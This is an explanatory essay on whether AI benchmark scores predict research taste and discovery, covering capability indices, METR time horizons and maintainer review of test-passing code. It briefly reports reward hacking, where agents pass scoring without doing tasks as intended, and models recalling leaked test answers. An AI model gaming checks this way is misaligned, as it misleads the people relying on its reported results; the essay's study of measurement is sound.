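# Does AI Progress on Benchmarks Predict Progress in Research Taste and Discovery?

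## What benchmarks measure and what research taste is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. Research taste is judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and when to drop them. Benchmark scores have risen quickly for years. Research taste has no answer key, so it is much less clear whether AI systems' taste has improved too, or whether higher scores bring them closer to making their own discoveries. The answer matters for science, and especially for AI, because an AI system with good research taste could help direct the development of its successors.

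### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots. It treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, plus a claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning that a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one without checking the working. Psychologists, who faced the same problem of linking scores to phenomena in personality tests, call the strength of that link construct validity.

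A raw score means little without reference points. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25%, so a score of 30% shows little ability, while 30% on questions that require a free numerical answer may be impressive. A human comparison also helps, but its usefulness depends on whether the humans are specialists or non-specialists and how long they had. Only 32.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

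Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, meaning tasks where someone can verify success quickly and cheaply, for instance by running a test suite or a proof checker. In the same review, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% set complete real-world tasks. Cost explains much of the reliance on checkable tasks. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, said on its podcast in 2026 that human grading of a thousand-item test would once have been "ludicrous", and that it is starting to make sense only now that some benchmarks consist of a few very large tasks. Success at a hard-to-check task, such as choosing a research direction, is slow or expensive to judge, or open to dispute.

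Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each of 60 benchmarks with the noise that a limited number of questions produces. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. Reaching human-level performance does not mean a benchmark is saturated, since two systems can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other.

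Contamination occurs when test material leaks into a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. In its written reasoning on one problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not, along with roughly the software version that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

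### The parts of research taste

Some definitions of research taste are broader than others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines it as judging, before any results are known, which experiments are worth running. The 2025 post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to go about it. A definition should also include knowing when to abandon an idea, since continuing with a bad one takes time away from better work.

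A plant scientist with one greenhouse may face all four decisions in a season. Suppose she has a grant to study tomato blight and notices that the plants on one bench ripen a week early.

Should she leave the blight and follow the ripening? If she does, and finds a useful gene, the choice will look brilliant, but that may take five years. Nobody will ever learn what five years on blight would have produced. An examiner who wanted to grade her decision would have a single outcome, mixed with luck, and nothing to compare it with. AI companies seem to keep this kind of decision for people. Kanke cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. (An agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as running code, to finish a task.)

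Suppose she does follow up on the ripening. She can swap plants between benches, which would help separate the effect of the bench from that of the plants, or she can sequence their genomes at many times the cost. The swap is a good experiment whichever way it comes out, because either result rules out a group of explanations. This makes experiments hard to grade, because a scorer who counts how often they "work" will reward people for testing what everyone already knew.

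After the swap, the moved plants ripen two days early. Whether that is a finding depends on how much tomatoes on the same bench normally differ. Jaffe and Sherburn had human experts and AI models direct machine-learning experiments under the same conditions. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later threw out any improvement from a single experiment that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Even with sound data, the verdict can depend on the threshold for success chosen beforehand. Kanke describes four AI agents that each proposed a test of the same hypothesis. All three reviewers, also AI models, read the four results as support. But three of the agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points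 and met it, while the fourth had set it at 8 and missed, so an automatic scorer would record three successes and a failure.

Three months later the scientist has found no pattern and has to decide whether to go on. If she stops, no one will know whether she stopped too early, and if she continues and succeeds, people will credit her judgment even if she was only being stubborn. There is little evidence on how AI systems make this decision. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea midway and typically cancelled experiments only because of software bugs. But it also bundled several training runs into each experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, which may partly explain why it appeared to quit so rarely.

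### What "predict" can mean

Suppose a developer releases one AI system a year. Each system takes the same benchmark and chooses 100 research projects. A panel of scientists follows the projects long enough to count how many prove worthwhile. The numbers here are invented.

| System | Benchmark score | Worthwhile projects out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 11 |
| Year 3 | 60 | 12 |
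| Year 4 | 80 | 30 |

A prediction of order is the claim that the system with the higher score is also better at the unmeasured ability. It holds in the table, since every system that scores higher also chooses better. A prediction of rate is the claim that when scores rise faster or slower, so does the unmeasured ability. It fails in the table because the score rises by 20 points every year, while the number of worthwhile projects chosen hardly changes for two years and then more than doubles. A prediction of level is the claim that a system that reaches a given score has a given unmeasured ability. If scientists who score 60 on this benchmark typically pick 30 worthwhile projects, someone might expect the same of the Year 3 system, but it picks 12. A prediction of level can also hold where a prediction of order fails. For example, most people who pass a driving test can drive, but the candidate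 with the fewest faults need not be the best driver.

Real benchmarks can also rank systems reliably even when their scores don't carry over to new data. In an example from Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Scores dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems stayed almost the same. Koyejo calls such a benchmark "a bad thermometer and a good compass". However, the new photographs posed the same kind of task as the old ones, and a ranking based on exam questions might not hold for research decisions. Koyejo also warns that training aimed at a particular test can disrupt the ranking.

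Jaffe and Sherburn compared their measure of experimental taste with a general index that combines many benchmarks. Until December 2025, the measure doubled for every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled for every 4.6. Higher-scoring systems tended to show more taste in both periods, but a forecast based on the earlier rate would have greatly underestimated taste in 2026.

GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that a web search does not answer, is the standard cautionary tale about predicting level. Adamczewski said on the Epoch AI podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than he saw when systems reached 50%. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that people expect more from benchmarks than they should, and that AI has had a large impact all the same. Burnham had said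 earlier in the conversation that a good GPQA score means a system can answer similar self-contained questions, and that the test was never going to show how much that helps a working scientist. His reading is fair, and it is a reason for caution about predicting level for anything as far from an exam question as choosing a research problem.

### Three expectations

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that scores correlate strongly even across subjects that seem unrelated, so a common factor (a single statistical dimension) accounts for much of the variation. If some general ability causes this correlation, research taste should improve along with other abilities, whether or not benchmarks test it. But Epoch AI also suggests that scores may rise together because companies work on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for each. An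 ability that nobody trains could then lag behind. Correlations between existing tests don't settle whether research taste will improve too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one skill should agree with each other, and that the pattern of agreement should also distinguish different skills. Nobody can check either condition for a skill that has no test.

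Others expect progress to concentrate where success is checkable. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, and rewards strengthen the behaviour behind the better ones. This works best when each attempt can be judged quickly and reliably. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve, and proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easier when a task has an objective answer, attempts can be checked in seconds and many at once, and the check has little noise and gives a graded score instead of a bare pass or fail. A scientific hypothesis meets few of these conditions, since it is easy to propose but can take years to test. If Wei is right, benchmarks consist of the kinds of tasks on which training works best, and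 their scores will overstate progress elsewhere. The overstatement could be smaller than this suggests, because people can make a task more checkable by preparing an answer key or test suite in advance, and skills may carry over from checkable tasks to the rest. Epoch AI reports that systems have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers probably never trained them, but it considers the extent of such transfer unsettled.

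A more sceptical view holds that discovery needs something that current tests do not measure. Test writers must already know the answer, or at least how to recognise one, whereas a discovery can change what people regard as a good answer. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that when a single selection rule dominates a field, ideas that do not fit it cannot survive. They draw a comparison with evolution, in which a trait that evolved for one function sometimes becomes decisive for another. They are criticising how AI researchers select ideas, but the concern also applies to AI systems that learn from scores. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invention directly by using an AI labeller to sort 540 solutions that models had submitted in their experiments. It found none with a structural component missing from the existing literature.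 The human experts' solutions contained no such component either, so the result does not strongly support the sceptics. Tasks with a 40-hour limit on computing may not call for invention.

### Why forecasters care

*You can't skip exploration* (2025) argues that research output depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. AI agents that write code quickly let people run more experiments, but only up to a point. A machine-learning experiment occupies expensive chips for hours or weeks, and faster coding does not shorten that. Once the chips are in constant use, further gains have to come from choosing experiments better and learning more from each. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast quoted in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, similarly argues that without better selection of experiments, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns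 due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by dividing the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score by the time an AI model needs. If the expert takes 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model takes 10, the model has twice the expert's taste. By this measure, doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for experiments. But the ratio compares time on the same machine, and extra time is not quite interchangeable with extra machines, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier results.

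Small changes in how fast taste improves can change a forecast substantially. The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a loop in which better AI chooses better experiments, which lead to better AI. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the model, taste doubles about every 8 points on the general index, and gains in taste alone are enough for runaway progress in 51% of simulations. When Jaffe and Sherburn used their own figure of 4.6 points, that share rose to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

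They also tried an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress sustains itself if each index point raises the log of research effort by more than 0.154. Cunningham's group had estimated about 0.09, leaving taste out. A doubling every 4.6 points adds ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.151 per point, to the log of effective computing power for experiments. With that addition, progress sustains itself over most of the group's plausible range for the returns to better researchers, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it no longer does so anywhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

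Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. Both assume that taste improves as fast per index point in leading AI companies' research as it does on eight small tasks with quick, clean scoring. The simulation of runaway progress also assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, especially the choice of problems, improve as fast as the part they measured. They write that their forecasting results are upper bounds if the choice of problems improves more slowly.

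## One index for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because the best systems soon saturate the older tests and older systems score close to zero on the newer ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests into one number for each model. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Anthropic applies a similar index to its own models to check whether their progress is accelerating. If one number can summarise tests of mathematics, programming and video games, it may also be a guide to abilities that nobody has tested, including research taste.

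### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

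Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its predicted score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates closely matched models well, but only over a narrow range of capability.

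A program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores. It can place old and new models on the same scale as long as their tests overlap. Here is an invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 50% | not taken |
| B (2024) | 88% | 27% |
| C (2025) | not taken | 73% |

If the old test's difficulty is set at 100, model A's capability is also 100, because A scores 50% on it. B scores 88% on the old test, which puts B 20 points above it, at 120, since σ(0.1 × 20) is 0.88. B scores 27% on the new test, so the new test is 10 points above B, at 130. C is 10 points above the new test, at 140, and therefore 40 points ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

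The real data are patchier, since Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's index score can also change even if the model hasn't, because Epoch AI refits the whole data set to include new results.

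The single number fits the scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict METR's time horizon, which is not part of the index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. This is good evidence that combining tests adds information, but METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, so they are fairly similar to the tasks in the benchmarks.

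### Why scores rise together

An index like this works only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found the same broad pattern of positive correlations in a separate data set of 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

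The correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations for this reason, and that tests covering only recent models may disagree more. Anyone choosing between two models released in the same month should expect benchmarks to agree less than 0.73 suggests.

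Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham reports that the first component captured about half the variation and had a positive weight on every benchmark. The second was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham was puzzled by this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

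Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Burnham filled the gaps with scores from similar models. This may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are. But Ho and colleagues found traces of the same specialisation without filling gaps. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

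Burnham calls the two possible explanations the "deep" world, where a single general ability raises all the scores, and the "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately because customers want all of them. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word in web text overtook specialised systems at one language task after another.

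Burnham reads the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, though they might buy such data even if it improved models in other areas too. However, Epoch AI reports that models rebuild large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, which shows some transfer between closely related skills.

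Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has trained on it, and checking whether it correlates with the rest. Scores on it should track the others in the deep world but lag in the contingent world. However, outsiders do not know what the models trained on, so they cannot tell what counts as unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by giving one copy of a model extra training in programming alone, then comparing its performance in chemistry or law with that of an untouched copy.

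In the contingent world, research taste would be an expensive ability to improve, because good training data for it are so slow to collect.

### From the common factor to research taste

Even in the deep world, the common factor might cover less than its name suggests. The benchmarks with the largest weights in Burnham's first component include GPQA, competition mathematics, FrontierMath, several programming tests and a set of games. A program can grade all of these. Their common factor could be general intelligence, or it could be skill at problems with definite answers. If Wei is right that training works best on checkable tasks, scores on all these tests could rise together even if research taste did not improve.

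Epoch AI also excludes some tests that rely on judgments that are harder to check. Every benchmark in the index needs a score between 0 and 1, which rules out tests such as WebDev Arena that rank models by head-to-head comparisons. A test of research taste could be included if experts marked it out of 100, but few such tests exist, and adding one or two to 41 benchmarks would hardly affect the index.

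Adding more tests might still not reveal the missing ability. The ADeLe Team, who favour a different approach, point out that factor analysis and similar methods can detect an ability only if models differ in it. An ability that nearly every model has, or that nearly every model lacks, explains none of the differences in their scores, so the analysis will not find it. Suppose no model released before 2026 could choose a good research problem. An analysis of those models would show a strong common factor and no sign that anything was missing, even if some of the tests required that skill.

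Psychologists found that IQ moderately predicts performance at work by measuring that performance separately, not by inferring it from the correlation between vocabulary and puzzle scores. Similarly, researchers can measure an AI model's taste directly and compare it with the index. Jaffe and Sherburn did this for machine-learning experiments, although the models' ranking changes on some other tests of judgment. Without such measurements, the common factor justifies a modest guess that the model with the higher index is more likely to have the better taste. The guess is safer for models released years apart than for close rivals.

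### Order without amount

To predict how fast taste will improve, the index also has to measure how much better one model is than another. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the data cannot support this claim.

His argument starts with ordinary exams. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. We can infer who is better as long as the test has some relationship to mathematical ability. To infer how much better, we need an almost exact relationship both between the score and what the test measures, and between what the test measures and what people care about.

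The index converts scores into capability points, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the spacing of the points comes from the formula. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% equals one unit of capability, as does a rise from 50% to 73%. The formula assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share that shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores still rank the models but no longer determine the distances between them.

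Choosing a different curve for all the benchmarks at once makes little difference. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried straight lines with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the S-shaped curves. He also accepts that the broad upward trend would survive. He is concerned about finer claims about speed. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizon also grew faster in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at roughly the same time, but benchmark makers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the new models did best, the index would have risen faster even if progress was steady. Lewis says his evidence for this is far from conclusive.

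Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had already doubted that adding more tests would cancel out such distortions. Benchmark makers all want tests that distinguish between current models, so their choices are not independent. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might therefore provide only three independent pieces of evidence.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis argues that they do not measure amounts of capability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On the index, the same history looks like a steady climb. The index closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures give much the same information on different scales, and the data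 don't show which scale is right.

A reader of Lewis's post gave the best reply, pointing out that temperature once had similar problems. Thermometers that use different materials agree at the temperatures where their makers calibrated them but give different readings elsewhere. Engineers handle this by listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, building a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and checking it continually. A forecaster of research taste could do the same. Index points wouldn't need to represent equal amounts of "true" capability, as long as the relationship between points and taste stayed the same.

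This seems right as a method, but the relationship has not been stable. Since December 2025, Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of taste has risen much faster per index point than before. Taste may have started to improve faster than other abilities, or each index point may now stand for more improvement than it used to. Plotting taste against time would remove this ambiguity, because the taste measure does not depend on the index.

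### Predicting results from a task's demands

ADeLe, short for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels, replaces the single number with a profile. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each rubric runs from 0 to 5 or more. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

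The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so abilities and demands share the same units. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question demands only 2 and 1 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where typical demands are 4 to 5. People could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason, depending on which score they saw.

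Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to estimate the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. The classifier uses the 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting from the model's average score alone also gives 0.5, because every question gets the same chance.

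| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, puts accuracy on new tasks at about 88%. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

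The ratings suggest that benchmark scores also rise together because many tests require abilities that their makers did not mean to measure. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mainly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details from the information it receives. If a medical test and a law test both depend on careful reading, their scores will correlate even if medical and legal skill are unrelated.

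The ADeLe Team argue that their scales are more stable than Epoch AI's index because a model's profile does not depend on which other models took the tests. This is an advantage, but the classifier still depends on the questions it was trained on, as the drop to 0.75 shows. In the first version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that the drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attributed this to gaps in the mix of demands the questions covered and a shortage of questions that the best models could not answer. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and even fewer of the questions would be difficult for current systems.

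ADeLe could in principle help with predictions of level, since it compares what a task requires with what a model can do. Someone applying the rubrics to the tomato scientist's choice between blight and early ripening might rate it high on critical thinking and on identifying relevant information. But none of the 18 scales measures judgment about which question is worth years of work. The classifier also learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and her decision would not provide an answer to mark.

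## Programming: passing tests and doing useful work

In programming, researchers can compare benchmark scores with how useful the work is in practice. Software maintainers can judge whether they would accept code that has passed its tests, and a randomised trial can measure whether AI saved them time. This makes programming the best-studied case of the gap between the two. A large gap would be a warning against relying on scores to predict how well AI makes research decisions, which are much harder to check.

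### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to address why models could not reliably do even low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, when AI capabilities were in some sense rising very fast. METR noted that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them, and the time a task takes a person is a natural measure of difficulty.

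METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

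P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-shaped function used in Epoch AI's index. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. A hypothetical agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.7 has a predicted chance of 33% on a two-hour task, 67% on a half-hour task and 80% on a 15-minute task, so its "80% horizon" is 15 minutes. The main difference from Epoch AI's index is that a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people, not on the models' scores.

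Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores them. METR also looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers check the suspicious runs.

Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of a task's difficulty for an AI must therefore come from something other than its length.

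### Fast growth and a shortage of hard tasks

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
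| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting, so more recent estimates for the same models differ somewhat. Both columns cover the same models, but the new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Lewis suspected a similar effect in Epoch AI's index, and here we can see its size. The trend is steep with either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks alone could change the doubling time by a month.

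The enlarged set soon became too easy to measure the best agents precisely. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When an agent completes nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, so the fitted curve is poorly constrained there. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

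METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40. Human times for the new tasks are again mostly estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

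### Is human time a good yardstick?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

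If Fithian is right, METR's chart overstates progress up to early 2025 relative to what followed. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so much of the progress between them fell in the easy stretch. The later rise from one hour to about 12 fell outside it.

The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each one as exact, though it may come from only a few attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. If all the times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error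 that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Another common complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low a standard for real work. METR replies that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's reply is a good defence of the growth rate, but the horizon could be far shorter for an employer who needs code to work nearly every time.

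The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times are new to the project. METR agrees, and compares those people to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knows the project might finish in a fraction of the time. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people assess the whole of the work instead of relying on automatic scoring. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, though it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined.

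METR's defence therefore supports the trend in horizons much better than their level. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the shortfall in level by comparing extrapolated horizons with the tasks that AI companies' staff give to agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds some error, but probably not enough to explain a 33-fold gap.

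### What automated tests miss

METR (2026) studied the gap more directly by asking maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, to review code that had passed its tests. AI agents had written the code to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned because of contamination. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python tools, reviewed 296 changes in total.

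The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them judge human-written changes and adjusted the results for how often they rejected those. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. After the adjustment, it was about half the benchmark score, so an agent that scored 60% would have produced acceptable code for about 30% of the problems.

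Some of the rejected changes did not properly fix the problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. More complete tests could have caught many of these failures, but poor code quality is harder to test for. For example, an agent might fix a bug by writing a new function for reading dates when the project already has one. Every test would pass, but anyone who later changed how the project handles dates would have to remember to update both functions. Tests that compare outputs can't detect this duplication, though a maintainer would notice it at once.

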